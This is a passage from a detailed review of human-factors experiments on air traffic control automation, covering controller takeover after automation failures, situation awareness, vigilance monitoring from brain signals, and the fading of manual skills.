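| Minimum | 22 | 25% | Also showed them on the radar and checked changes the controller was considering | 6 |
| Moderate | 27 | 50% | Also suggested resolutions, including last-minute turns | 15 |
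| Maximum | 36 | 100% | Resolved conflicts by itself within set limits | 2 |

The software detected 2,323 conflicts, and 25 became losses of separation. Mercer and colleagues report that 60 percent of the losses came in the Moderate stage and that the Baseline and Maximum stages had equal numbers. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) reports two losses in the Maximum stage, so the Baseline stage also had two, which leaves six for the Minimum stage.

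Overall performance was best in the Maximum stage. Controllers handled twice as much traffic as in the Baseline stage, with no more losses of separation. They rated their workload just under 2 on a six-point scale, compared with nearly 3 in the other stages, and found this stage the most acceptable.

Two losses in each stage are weak evidence that the stages were equally safe, though. If losses occur independently, the counts are consistent with either stage being more than ten times as dangerous as the other. Cabrall and colleagues traced both Maximum losses to faults in the simulation. In one, a person playing a pilot did not keep to the altitude the controller had assigned. In the other, a scripting error sent two departing aircraft into the sector too close together. It is fair to discount the loss caused by the scripting error, but real pilots also fail to follow instructions, and a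 separation system has to cope when they do.

The 15 losses in the Moderate stage, about one every quarter of an hour across the five sectors, are harder to explain by chance. Controllers still had to find and resolve every conflict, with 50% more aircraft than in the Baseline stage. The Moderate stage also had about as many conflicts as the Maximum stage, although its lighter traffic should have produced only a little over half as many. Mercer and colleagues suggested that the controllers' own manoeuvres were creating new conflicts.

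This doesn't prove that partial automation is more dangerous than full automation. Traffic, data link and software all changed between stages, and nobody tested the Moderate tools with 18 aircraft or the Maximum tools with 27. The stages also ran in a fixed order, so controllers had the most practice by the last one. A simple explanation is that 27 aircraft were too many for one person to separate, even with good advice, and that the software took over a job the controllers could no longer do.

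### High awareness on a questionnaire

The controllers also rated their own situation awareness highest in the Maximum stage. This seems to contradict the experiments in which people who did less knew less. Part of the explanation may be the questionnaire, which asks for three ratings and combines them into one score:

$$\text{awareness} = \text{understanding} + \text{spare capacity} - \text{demand on attention}$$

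Each rating runs from 1 to 7, so the score can range from −5 to 13. A controller with a moderate understanding of the traffic (4), plenty of spare capacity (7) and very little to do (1) scores 10, which counts as high awareness. The average in the Maximum stage was just above 10. The controllers may have understood the traffic well, but low workload alone could have produced much of that score.

The rules of the Maximum stage also limited what controllers needed awareness for. Controllers shared responsibility for separation with the software, but they were not accountable for a loss of separation if the software had not detected the conflict or alerted them to it. That rule is reasonable when one person has 36 aircraft on the screen, but it means that controllers were no longer the declared fallback for missed conflicts in the stage with the best results.

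### How controllers and software passed conflicts between them

In the Maximum stage, the software began working on a conflict eight minutes before the predicted loss of separation. If it could find only a drastic solution, such as a turn of more than 60 degrees or a delay of more than 90 seconds, it marked the conflict in yellow and left it to the controller. Two minutes before the predicted loss, TSAFE could send an instruction to turn by itself. Controllers could act before the software did, and a new command let them stop it from sending instructions to a particular aircraft.

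Cabrall and colleagues counted 709 changes of route, height or speed sent to aircraft by data link during this stage:

| Who sent the change, and when | Number |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 288 |
| Controller, with no predicted conflict | 151 |
| Controller, before the software started on the conflict | 97 |
| Controller, after the software had started on it | 173 |

Controllers were involved in 59 percent of the changes even in the most automated stage. TSAFE sent only 36 of the software's 288 changes. These controllers were far more active than participants who watch a machine do everything, which may be one reason the arrangement worked.

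The blocking command addresses a problem from 2008, when controllers and TSAFE sometimes sent turns that cancelled each other out. It lets a controller block the software before choosing a manoeuvre. Controllers blocked aircraft 100 times, usually together with the other aircraft in the conflict. The blocks lasted 115 seconds on average and 379 seconds at most. During that time, the aircraft had no automatic last-minute turn to protect them if the controller became busy elsewhere.

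The five controllers used this freedom very differently. The one in sector 38 resolved conflicts early, blocked the software most often and distrusted TSAFE. This controller and others complained that TSAFE could only turn aircraft, although stopping a climb was often simpler. The sector 38 controller also described seeing a coming loss of separation before the computer detected it. The controller in sector 49 left most of the work to the software and never rated the workload above 2.

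If Endsley and Kiris's result applies here, the controller in sector 38, who kept more control, should have been better prepared for a failure. The simulation didn't test this, because the software never failed. Each controller also stayed in one sector, so the effects of temperament and traffic are hard to separate. The controller in sector 49 had more time and space, and few flights there were climbing or descending.

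### A screen that stays blank until there is a conflict

In the 2012 simulation, controllers could look for conflicts whenever they liked. *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, by Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, describes a May 2015 NASA experiment that removed that possibility. Eight retired controllers, averaging 24.9 years' experience, each worked alone in a simulated high-altitude sector. Traffic peaked at 18 aircraft (1x) or 22 (1.2x), and runs lasted 20 or 60 minutes.

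In one condition, the radar display showed no aircraft until the software predicted a conflict. All the traffic then appeared, with the conflicting pair highlighted, and the controller chose a manoeuvre and issued it by radio. The aircraft disappeared again once the software no longer predicted any conflict. In the comparison condition, the display worked normally. Controllers looked for conflicts themselves and pressed a key when they found one.

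The blank screen ensured that controllers knew nothing about the traffic before the warning; nobody proposed it as a real design. If knowing the traffic helps, controllers should have needed longer to find a solution with it than without it.

In the combined results, controllers issued an instruction within 30 seconds for 49 percent of the conflicts when the screen had been blank and for 59 percent when they had found the conflict themselves. The gap was 10 percentage points at 1x and 13 at 1.2x. It appeared both for pairs in level flight and for pairs with at least one aircraft climbing or descending.

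The comparison has several weaknesses, and they don't all push the same way:

- Controllers normally move aircraft labels around so that they don't overlap, but they couldn't do this while the screen was blank. Some may have had to tidy the labels before they could deal with the conflict.
- A controller who finds a conflict has already studied the two aircraft before pressing the key, so part of the thinking happened before the clock started. A controller who forgot to press the key at once would have looked faster still.
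- The clock also left out the time controllers spent finding conflicts. The software did that part for the controllers with the blank screen.
- Controllers may not move an aircraft in a neighbour's sector without permission, so they sometimes waited for it to arrive.

The results can also be used to roughly check the head-on example, which allowed 30 seconds between noticing the pair and finishing the instruction. With the blank screen, about half of the instructions took longer than that, and the average was about 47 seconds. If a controller took 47 seconds after a 90-second warning, and one aircraft then turned, the pair would pass about 2.6 miles apart instead of 3.8. However, most of the conflicts in the experiment were much less urgent, and controllers would presumably work faster if they had to.

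### What happened in the longer runs

The speed advantage almost disappeared when the researchers looked at the 60-minute runs alone. In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues also compared workload and situation awareness in those runs. The table averages the two traffic levels.

| 60-minute runs | Screen blank until a conflict | Controller finds conflicts |
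|---|---|---|
| Instruction within 30 seconds | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to instruction | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 6) | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 72% | 76% |
| Time to give a correct answer | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

Most of the advantage in the combined results must therefore have come from the 20-minute runs. Mercer and colleagues thought that controllers might have been fresher in those runs, and that finding every conflict by hand for an hour had tired them. Some advantage remained in the heavier traffic, where controllers who found their own conflicts issued 59 percent of instructions within 30 seconds, compared with 49 percent after a blank screen. At 1x traffic, there was almost no difference.

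By contrast, the average time was 23 seconds shorter with the blank screen, but with only eight controllers, the difference was not statistically significant. The averages can differ even when the shares of quick instructions are nearly equal, because some conflicts took very long. For example, if a controller resolves half the conflicts in 20 seconds and the other half in 116, the average is 68.

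Screen recordings suggest that much of this delay was deliberate. Slow resolution can be a sign of good awareness, because a controller who has been following the traffic can see that a conflict is still several minutes away and that the best solution will be available later, perhaps after a third aircraft has passed.

Waiting uses up time, however. Controllers who found their own conflicts issued many instructions less than 200 seconds before the predicted loss of separation, while those with the blank screen issued very few that late. The controllers with the blank screen knew less about the traffic but usually acted with more time left, because the software warned them early and they dealt with the conflict immediately. That margin depended on the early warning. If it had come late, they would have had to work out the traffic situation in the time they needed to turn the aircraft.

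The evidence that they knew less is fairly thin. Only the difference in answering time was significant, and it was about one second. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing alone would score 50 percent, which makes differences in accuracy smaller than differences in knowledge. If controllers guessed whenever they didn't know, 72 percent correct means they knew about 45 percent of the answers, and 76 percent correct means they knew about 52 percent. With eight people, even a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

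### Simpler solutions

A good solution to a conflict is quick, avoids creating another conflict, adds little time to the flight and fits with what the controller plans for the rest of the sector. Mercer and colleagues concluded from the 60-minute runs that controllers who had not looked for conflicts probably considered fewer factors and chose simpler manoeuvres. In the recordings, too, controllers seemed to fix each problem as it appeared instead of working it into a longer plan.

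The researchers didn't score the quality of the solutions, and the blank screen encouraged simple ones. A controller who turns an aircraft off its route has to give a second instruction later to bring it back. But as soon as the turn removed the conflict, the traffic disappeared, and the controller had to switch the display back on by hand to see when the aircraft could return, which some found cumbersome. Changing an aircraft's height was easier because it needs less follow-up. A milder design, such as the dimmed display of 2008, would not have this problem.

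A simple manoeuvre can be safe, so cruder solutions may use more fuel and time without causing losses of separation. They affect safety more in crowded airspace.

If the software had missed a conflict, the two aircraft would never have appeared on the blank screen. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that experienced controllers can usually resolve a conflict they did not find themselves if the software finds it early enough.

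### Automating the routine work instead

Another way to relieve controllers is to automate routine work such as handoffs and leave conflict detection to them. Claudatos (2018) examined this in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, using archived data from a simulation. Eight retired controllers looked for conflicts at current traffic levels and at 1.2 times those levels, with and without automation of their routine tasks.

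Heavier traffic raised the participants' workload and made them worse at detecting conflicts, but the decline in detection was statistically significant only when they also had to do the routine tasks. This fits the earlier results on competing tasks. With so few participants, a real decline can easily miss significance, so the result doesn't show that automation removed the effect of traffic altogether.

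The controllers were slowest to detect conflicts in the lighter traffic with automation, when they had the least to do. Claudatos suggested that they may have been underloaded. If so, relieving a controller of routine work helps in a busy sector but can do harm in a quiet one. A quiet sector usually has more free airspace in which to turn an aircraft, but slow detection still leaves less time to act when two aircraft are flying towards each other.

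## Automation that stops or malfunctions after a period of supervision

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) switched off the separation software, whereas NASA's simulations kept it running. Eight volunteers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands watched software run a sector until an alarm signalled that it had stopped, and then separated the traffic themselves. No aircraft lost separation, but the volunteers' workload rose sharply when they took over.

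### Seven minutes or twenty-nine

The sector held about 12 aircraft at a time. The software detected and resolved conflicts, sent each flight towards its exit point and handed it to the next sector. While it worked, participants could watch but not intervene. In half of the 11-minute runs, the software failed after seven minutes, and participants had to control the traffic manually for the remaining four minutes and resolve four conflicts.

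Kim and colleagues tested whether taking over was harder after a longer period of supervision. Early failures came after 7 minutes of supervision, and late failures came after 29 minutes spread over three runs with pauses in between. Each participant worked two blocks of four runs, with one early and one late failure in each block. The researchers scripted all of the software's actions so that all eight participants saw it handle the same traffic in the same way.

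The experiment was Kim's master's project. The 2022 paper describes the participants as four staff members and four students, while Kim's 2019 thesis, *Enhancement of Air Traffic Controller's Task Engagement for Smooth Transition*, lists six master's students and two doctoral researchers. None had worked as a controller. According to the thesis, half knew the field well from their own research and the rest had learned the basics in courses.

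### Questions to keep the supervisor engaged

Researchers often measure situation awareness by asking people about the traffic, as Sethumadhavan did when the simulation froze. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of question to keep awareness up. About every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar display showed a yes-or-no question. The participant had 30 seconds to find the answer on the display, and a counter showed the number of right and wrong answers.

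The questions followed the three levels of situation awareness. Participants might be asked whether a particular aircraft was a heavy type (perception), whether an aircraft would enter the sector within a few minutes (comprehension), or whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a later conflict with a third (projection). They got an easier mix of perception and comprehension questions in one block and a harder mix of comprehension and projection questions in the other.

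Kim expected the harder questions to make supervision more work but the takeover less jarring, because someone who had just been projecting flight paths would have less catching up to do.

Participants took longer to answer the harder questions but got about as many right. That score means little, because a guess had a 50% chance of being correct and four of the eight participants found some of the harder questions ambiguous. They said they valued questions about pairs of aircraft that were about to come into conflict. One participant found questions about the number of aircraft on a route unhelpful, but another said that working out the answer gave a much better picture of the traffic. One said the questions had at least interrupted a daydream.

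### What happened at the takeover

Participants rated their workload every two minutes. The rating one minute after the failure was much higher than those before it, but it rose less when participants had been answering the harder questions. Kim and colleagues found the smallest gap between supervising and controlling when the failure came late and the questions were harder.

This could mean that the harder questions prepared people for the takeover. But the questions stopped when the software did, so people who had been answering hard ones lost a demanding task just as the manual work began. The total may have risen less for that reason alone. Because every participant got questions of some kind, the experiment also can't show that asking questions is better than asking none.

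Kim had also expected workload to rise more after late failures, but found that it was lower after them. Kim attributes this to practice. Most participants struggled in their first two runs and then worked out a strategy. The more experienced ones could predict how many failures the second block would contain.

The smaller jump in workload did not measurably improve control. Question difficulty had no significant effect on how far apart the aircraft stayed, how many instructions participants gave or how long the short-term conflict alert was active. But with eight participants, this kind of comparison would usually miss a moderate effect. It has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is larger than its typical variation from person to person.

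#### Did longer supervision bring aircraft closer together?

The timing of the failure had a significant effect on the average minimum separation. The 2022 paper does not give the direction of the effect, but the thesis reports that it depended on the difficulty of the questions. With the easier questions, separation was larger when the failure came after 7 minutes of supervision than after 29, and with the harder questions the reverse was true.

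These results are hard to reconcile with the statistics. If timing had opposite effects under the two sets of questions, those effects would partly cancel, making the overall effect of timing smaller than the interaction between timing and questions. Yet the overall effect was significant and the interaction was not. This can happen if participants varied much more in the interaction than in the overall effect, or if the thesis describes medians while the test compared means. Either way, the result doesn't show that longer supervision made the takeover less safe.

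It is also unclear whether larger or smaller distances would be worse. All the distances were above 5 nautical miles, and turning aircraft further than necessary increases separation but lengthens their flights. In the thesis, aircraft strayed further from their direct routes after late failures, but that difference could be due to chance.

Participants varied more in how many turns they ordered after late failures. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people had lost attention during the long wait and then needed follow-up instructions to correct their first attempts. If so, an average over participants would hide the problem, because it would appear only in the slowest or least efficient of them. Eight participants are too few to study that group.

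### An easy outage in fast traffic

In the Delft study, eight volunteers each handled four failures with four conflicts per failure, about 128 conflicts in all, without losing separation. In NASA's 2008 simulation, controllers lost separation in a quarter of the late conflicts. The Delft volunteers were hardly better at the job than working controllers, so the difference in results must come from the task.

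Several features made recovery easier. An alarm announced the failure, making it obvious, as Bainbridge recommended. The display and the handoffs kept working. A pair of aircraft in conflict turned amber on the screen before the short-term alert turned it red, and Kim observed that the colour immediately drew participants' attention. Participants lost the software that resolved conflicts but still had help finding them.

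Participants also had no radio. They changed an aircraft's direction by dragging a line on the screen and its speed by turning the mouse wheel. The experiment therefore left out the time it takes to transmit an instruction and wait for the pilot, which was 20 of the 70 seconds in the head-on example.

All the aircraft flew at one flight level, about 29,000 feet. This made conflicts easier to detect, because nobody had to compare altitudes, but it also ruled out changing altitude, which can be the quickest way to resolve a conflict.

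The simulation ran at double speed, which made the task harder. Participants saw 22 minutes of traffic in 11 minutes, so they had one minute to respond to a conflict that was two minutes away in flying time.

Conflicts came at about one a minute, so a person who needs 40 seconds for each, as in the earlier backlog calculation, could keep up. Kim and colleagues therefore tested an outage in which a person who starts slowly can still catch up, unlike one at three times normal traffic.

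Surprise was limited too. The researchers told participants beforehand that the software might fail, and it then failed in every second run.

Some participants still reported difficulties. One relied on the automation to predict the traffic and needed time to adapt once it was off. Another was concentrating on one conflict and was surprised by a second. A third felt well informed while controlling by hand but poorly informed just after the failure, and thought this could be dangerous. These remarks fit the out-of-the-loop problem better than the separation figures do. However, the participants knew what the experiment was about, and nobody checked their remarks against what they actually knew at that moment.

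Kim and colleagues doubt that controllers should use such questions on the job. The questions distract controllers, don't explain what the software is doing, and give no practice in separating aircraft. The researchers suggest using them in training, where they could direct a student's attention while the software demonstrates the job.

### Tools that mark an unsolved conflict as handled

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, used malfunctions that, unlike an alarm, signalled to controllers that they could keep relying on the software. Twenty professional controllers from the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, worked a busy en-route sector with more than 15 aircraft at a time and up to three simultaneous conflicts. Technical problems spoiled the data from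 three controllers.

The simulation had three phases of eight minutes each, in the same order for everyone:

1. In the first phase, controllers had a full set of tools. One slightly changed the speed of aircraft in conflict and put a clock symbol on their labels to show that it was dealing with them. Others listed coming conflicts, warned when an aircraft left its planned path and hid details of irrelevant flights. Data link replaced the radio for 60 percent of the traffic.
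2. In the second phase, the tools disappeared, which left roughly what controllers have today.
3. In the third phase, the tools came back but malfunctioned. The conflict solver marked aircraft as managed and did not solve the conflict, and the conflict detector predicted conflicts that made no sense.

The false clock symbol is worse than an ordinary missed conflict because it indicates that the software is already acting. A controller who notices two aircraft converging therefore has a reason to look elsewhere, and has to check whether the separation is really growing to catch the error.

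The paper dates from May 2026, but the experiment is probably much older. Its ethics approval number is from 2017, and several of the institutions also worked together on STRESS, a European project described in *Periodic Reporting for period 4* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. STRESS used brain waves, heart rate and other signals to study how controllers would cope with highly automated systems, including errors and failures.

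#### What the researchers measured

Borghini and colleagues did not count missed conflicts or losses of separation. Once a minute, a window asked the controllers how satisfied they were with the way they were managing the traffic, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the computer timed the answer. An expert observer rated each phase on the same scale. The researchers combined the three numbers:

$$\text{performance} = \frac{\text{expert's rating}}{\text{controller's own rating}} \times \frac{1}{\text{reaction time}}$$

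The formula is meant to correct for people who overrate themselves and to reward quick thinking, but it has odd consequences. If the expert and the controller both rate the work 4 and the controller takes two seconds to answer, the score is 0.5. If the controller instead rates the same work 2, the score doubles. A controller whose work both rate as terrible also scores as well as one whose work both rate as excellent.

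The expert gave only one rating per phase, so any minute-to-minute change within a phase comes from the controller's satisfaction and the speed of the answer. A controller busy with three conflicts may be right to delay answering the question.

The paper's main subject is the "human performance envelope", the range of mental conditions within which a person works acceptably. Borghini and colleagues estimated workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from electrical activity recorded on the scalp. They then tested how well the past of each signal predicted the others and treated the useful predictions as links in a network. Each of the five conditions became a corner of a pentagon, at a distance from the centre given by

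$$\frac{\text{centrality} \times \text{density}}{\text{disorder}}$$

Centrality measures how strongly the other conditions point to this one, density is the share of possible links that exist, and disorder measures how irregular the pattern of links is. The pentagon's area is the size of the envelope.

#### No clear change between the phases

The three phases did not differ significantly in the performance score, the controllers' satisfaction, the expert's ratings or the size of the envelope. Borghini and colleagues suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation.

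The envelope differed between each controller's best and worst moments, averaging 0.11 in area at the best and 0.07 at the worst. The researchers consider this result exploratory and caution that picking out extreme moments can exaggerate such a difference. The result adds little to the question of recovery, because "best" and "worst" refer to the performance score. Only 16 percent of the worst moments fell in the malfunction phase, compared with the third expected from an even spread.

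The malfunctions could still have been harmful. A controller who overlooked an unsolved conflict because of the clock symbol might have felt satisfied and answered the question at once, and so scored well.

The order of the phases is also a problem. The malfunctions began just after controllers had spent eight minutes working with few tools, so they should have had an up-to-date picture of the traffic. A similar period of manual work improved detection in Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy's experiment. The removal of the tools after the first phase is more like an outage, but those tools had assisted the controllers without replacing them.

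### Giving work back when vigilance falls

If a period of manual work restores attention, software could schedule one whenever the controller needs it. The software would have to detect that need without asking, because a working controller can't keep stopping to rate fatigue or trust. The European research project MINIMA tried to detect it from brain signals.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested an adaptive automation system on 14 professional Italian controllers. The controllers supervised arrivals and departures based on real traffic at Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each 45-minute scenario. In one scenario, automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other, the system reviewed the controller's vigilance every five minutes, switched to a lower level of automation if vigilance had been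 mostly low, and switched back when it recovered. The order of the scenarios was randomized, with about half the controllers starting with each.

At the lower level, controllers had to accept arriving aircraft and issue changes of height and speed by hand. The sector also grew, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen, much as they did at Delft. The software highlighted conflicts due within 60 seconds but left the controller to resolve them. It also used an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft the controller hadn't looked at in the time the aircraft took to fly 1.5 nautical miles, about 22 seconds at 250 knots.

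#### How the system estimated vigilance

Vigilance here means staying alert to outside signals over a long period. Fifteen electrodes recorded brain activity at several frequencies. Slower rhythms generally strengthen and faster ones weaken as people become drowsy, but the pattern differs between people, so the system had to learn each controller's pattern.

The researchers developed the vigilance measure using a 15-minute session in which a controller supervised automated traffic. They asked the controller one question in the third minute and another in the fifth, then left them to watch. They assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. A machine-learning program found the combination of signals that best separated the two periods and turned it into a score from 0 (low) to 1 (high).

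So the program learned to distinguish the start of a dull task, when there were questions, from the end, when there were none. The controllers' vigilance probably fell between those periods, but nobody tested whether they had begun to miss things.

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) provides some support from a simpler task. Thirteen students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared, and their performance fell as their vigilance did. The brain signals that accompanied the decline looked much the same in professional controllers supervising the Munich traffic. Classification of the controllers' vigilance was at most 84 percent accurate. It was slightly less accurate with two electrodes instead of fifteen, though controllers would probably be more willing to wear two.

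Researchers have not settled on one brain measure of vigilance. Di Flumeri and colleagues say that fast beta activity increases with vigilance, whereas the 2026 envelope paper, which has several of the same authors, scores vigilance as the negative of beta activity at the front of the head. Reversing the sign does not change the size of the envelope, which depends only on how well the signals predict one another, but it would matter a great deal to a system that uses the score to decide when to hand over work.

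#### More alert, by the system's own measure

| | Automation always high | Automation adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Workload questionnaire score | 38 | 43 |

The differences in average score and time at low vigilance were statistically significant, but the differences in workload and in how much the controllers said their minds had wandered were not.

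A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that controllers were more prepared to take over. The lower level of automation gave them things to do and questions to answer, and the program had learned to classify the brain activity of people who were being questioned as "high vigilance". Part of the improvement could just reflect that the controllers were busier.

The eye-tracking results have a similar weakness. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner when automation was adjusted, but at the lower automation level they had to accept each new aircraft by hand, which gave them a reason to look at it right away. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second. Di Flumeri and colleagues had planned to treat more fixations as a sign of vigilance, but then interpreted the lower number as a sign that controllers were looking more carefully. Either reading is possible, so the fixation rate is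 weak evidence about vigilance.

The experiment also lacked a comparison in which automation changed at random times or on a fixed schedule, so we can't tell whether the brain signals were useful or whether any regular period of manual work would have done as well. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge this. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy got their improvement with a fixed schedule and no brain signals. An independent test would be especially useful because four of the MINIMA researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field, and had patented the method behind the vigilance score.

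#### No takeover to measure

The MINIMA project aimed to keep controllers ready for an automation failure, but its trials never included one. Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluation Results*, the project's report on the trials, that the goal was to detect and offset falling vigilance before controllers were out of the loop, not to cause out-of-the-loop episodes.

Di Flumeri and colleagues write that they couldn't measure the controllers' performance because controllers have nothing to do when the software does everything, although their abstract lists performance measures among those that confirmed the results. Berberian and colleagues calculated the share of time without conflicts, but that depends on the software as well as the controller, and in the scenario with fixed automation it would mostly reflect the software. A planned failure at the end of each scenario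 would have measured the controllers' performance directly. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European body that funded the project, still lists improved safety and performance among the benefits in *MItigating Negative Impacts of Monitoring high levels of Automation*, its summary of MINIMA, although the trials support the claim about vigilance and not the one about safety.

The design also carries a risk because it responds to low alertness by handing work to controllers, who are then least prepared for it. A test of failures might have exposed this risk. The problem was mild in the trials because conflicts were rare and the display highlighted the urgent ones. In busier traffic, it might be better to return work while the controller is still alert, which again suggests using a timetable.

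### How quickly does awareness go?

In these three experiments, only MINIMA's vigilance scores were measured throughout a long period of supervision. They suggest that vigilance declines over tens of minutes, which is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit. But a controller can be vigilant without having situation awareness. A well-rested controller who has just entered the room is alert but knows nothing about the traffic, which is why Bainbridge's plant operators came in early.

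Knowledge of the traffic can go out of date much faster, because the traffic itself changes. Each Delft run contained 30 aircraft, with about 12 in the sector at once. If 12 were there at the start, the other 18 arrived over 11 minutes, or about 1.6 a minute, and at that rate the sector exchanged all 12 in a little over seven minutes. Suppose a participant knew every aircraft when supervision began and then stopped paying attention. If each aircraft spent the same time in the sector, the share of the traffic the participant had ever known after $t$ minutes would be

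$$1 - \frac{t}{7.3}$$

That is half after less than four minutes and almost nothing after seven. At normal speed, the same exchange would take about 15 minutes.

By this estimate, seven minutes was long enough for nearly every aircraft to be replaced, so the early and late failures at Delft were equally bad for anyone who had stopped following the traffic. The participants knew more than such a person would, because they kept glancing at the display and answering questions. But their knowledge would depend much more on how well they had watched during the last few minutes than on whether supervision had lasted 7 minutes or 29. The longer period could still matter by causing boredom. As Kim acknowledges, the pauses between runs weakened the test of this, because they gave participants a chance to recover.

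The lack of a clear difference between 7 and 29 minutes could therefore mean either that participants kept their awareness throughout or that they lost most of it before the first failure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no condition in which people took over after a minute or two, or had been controlling the traffic all along. It also didn't test what participants knew at the moment of failure. They filled in questionnaires about their awareness after each block of runs, when they had already controlled the traffic by hand twice.

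To measure the loss, researchers would have to test a range of supervision times, some shorter than an aircraft's stay in the sector and some much longer, and expose each person to few failures. They would have to stop the simulation when the automation fails and ask about the aircraft then on the screen. Even sessions lasting half an hour or a day would not measure the loss of manual skill, which fades over months.

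How long people need to regain awareness is a separate question that may matter more for safety. NASA's blank-screen experiment gives a partial answer, but only for cases in which software still points out each conflict. The Delft experiment was better suited to measuring this time after an outage, because it had an alarm from which to time responses and a computer that recorded every command. Kim and colleagues counted those commands but did not report how long participants took to give the first one.

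## How fast manual skills fade without practice

A controller who takes over after an outage needs manual skill as well as knowledge of the traffic. The controller can regain that knowledge by studying the display but can't restore a faded skill during an emergency.

In 1998, the National Research Council panel described the size of the decline in controllers' skills as "not well-known" and called for urgent research. Since then, nobody appears to have published measurements of how well controllers separate traffic after, say, one month, six months and two years without practice. The closest evidence comes from a very small study of military controllers and from research on other skills and other jobs.

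The panel also pointed out that some skill losses don't matter. Controllers may have become worse at gathering data by hand as machines took over that work, without harming safety. The panel was more concerned about software that recommends resolutions, because controllers who rely on it may get worse at resolving conflicts themselves. With software that only displays future conflicts, controllers might get worse at projecting flight paths in their heads but better at resolving conflicts, because they would see each problem more clearly. If an outage removed the display, they would lose that benefit and still be worse at projecting flight paths.

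### Five military controllers

ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone (2022), in *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling*, tested five Dutch military controllers twice in a simulator, with two to four months between the tests. All five were qualified or training to guide aircraft in to land. Each test used a version of their hardest examination scenario. At the end the landing system failed, and the controller had to talk an aircraft down using radar, which controllers rarely do in real life. An instructor scored the work out of 10, and anyone below standard in the first test had to retrain before the break.

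The average score over all the skills was 7.0 both times. The average for busy traffic fell from 6.8 to 6.2, and the average for the radar talk-down rose from 7.4 to 7.6. These averages mean little, as the individual scores for busy traffic show.

| Controller | Last busy traffic before first test | First score | Last busy traffic before second test | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor, novice level | 18 months | 7 | 3.5 months | 5 |
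| Instructor, expert level | 18 months | 5 | 3.5 months | 7 |
| Student | 3 months | 7 | 2 months | 6 |
| Licensed controller | Working shifts | 7 | Working shifts | 7 |
| Licensed controller | Working shifts | 8 | Working shifts | 6 |

ten Hove and colleagues thought the results matched a model in which novices lose skill quickly, while experts keep it for longer and soon regain it. But the novice-level instructor did well after 18 months away from busy traffic and badly after three and a half, with three practice sessions in between. A licensed controller who had been working shifts all along dropped by just as much. Scores can evidently change by two points for reasons other than disuse, such as a bad day or a harder version of the scenario. With so few people, the study can't separate those reasons from real decay.

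There are some clues that scanning deteriorates. In the second test, the novice-level instructor looked at a smaller part of the display and needed 31 instructions to talk the aircraft down, compared with an average of 16. Some participants and instructors described controllers losing their regular scanning cycle and concentrating on conflicting flights while missing others. If scanning is among the first skills to fade, an unpractised controller will find missed conflicts especially hard to handle, because only scanning can reveal them.

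### Months to lose half

Psychologists have measured skill decay far more thoroughly outside aviation. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of skills with a physical component, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. On average, people who stopped using a skill took about 6.5 months to lose half the accuracy they had gained in training, and about 13 months to lose half the speed.

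The analysis also gives the loss in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. At that rate, someone with average accuracy would fall to about the 32nd percentile of the original group after six months.

The half-lives are hard to apply to controllers. If people lose accuracy at a steady 0.08 standard deviations a month and lose half their gain from training in 6.5 months, the whole gain was only about one standard deviation. Controllers train for years and presumably gain much more. They would take much longer to lose half of it if they lose the same amount each month as other people, but still 6.5 months if they lose the same share.

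Even a slow loss could matter when time is short. In the 2025 experiment with Australian students, the time taken to resolve a missed conflict had a standard deviation of about 26 seconds. If controllers varied as much and slowed by 0.06 standard deviations a month, a year without practice would add about 19 seconds. In the head-on example with two minutes' warning, that delay would reduce the closest approach from 4.7 miles to 3.4. Experienced controllers probably vary less than students, so the real delay could be shorter.

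How fast a skill fades also depends on the type of task. According to the *Safety Issue Report* (2021) from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), people forget procedures with many steps especially easily. Complex skills that combine several abilities may last longer if people have practised them thoroughly. The agency cautioned that complex skills in aviation have been little researched, and that some of its conclusions come from medicine and the military.

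Separating traffic involves both kinds of skill. Judging whether two aircraft will pass too close is a well-practised skill that combines perception and prediction, so it may last fairly well. Coordinating with the next sector and working through the steps after a radar failure are procedures, which probably fade sooner. EASA also warns that people who are out of practice must concentrate harder on each task, which leaves less attention for anything else. A controller handling several developing conflicts during an outage has hardly any attention to spare.

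Researchers can easily underestimate the loss because people relearn a skill while being tested on it. In *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), 150 participants learned four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and returned after a month. The results showed that the way performance is measured and analysed can bias estimates of decay, especially when people are relearning. For example, a score averaged over half an hour could hide a poor first five minutes, which in an outage may decide whether aircraft lose separation.

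### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

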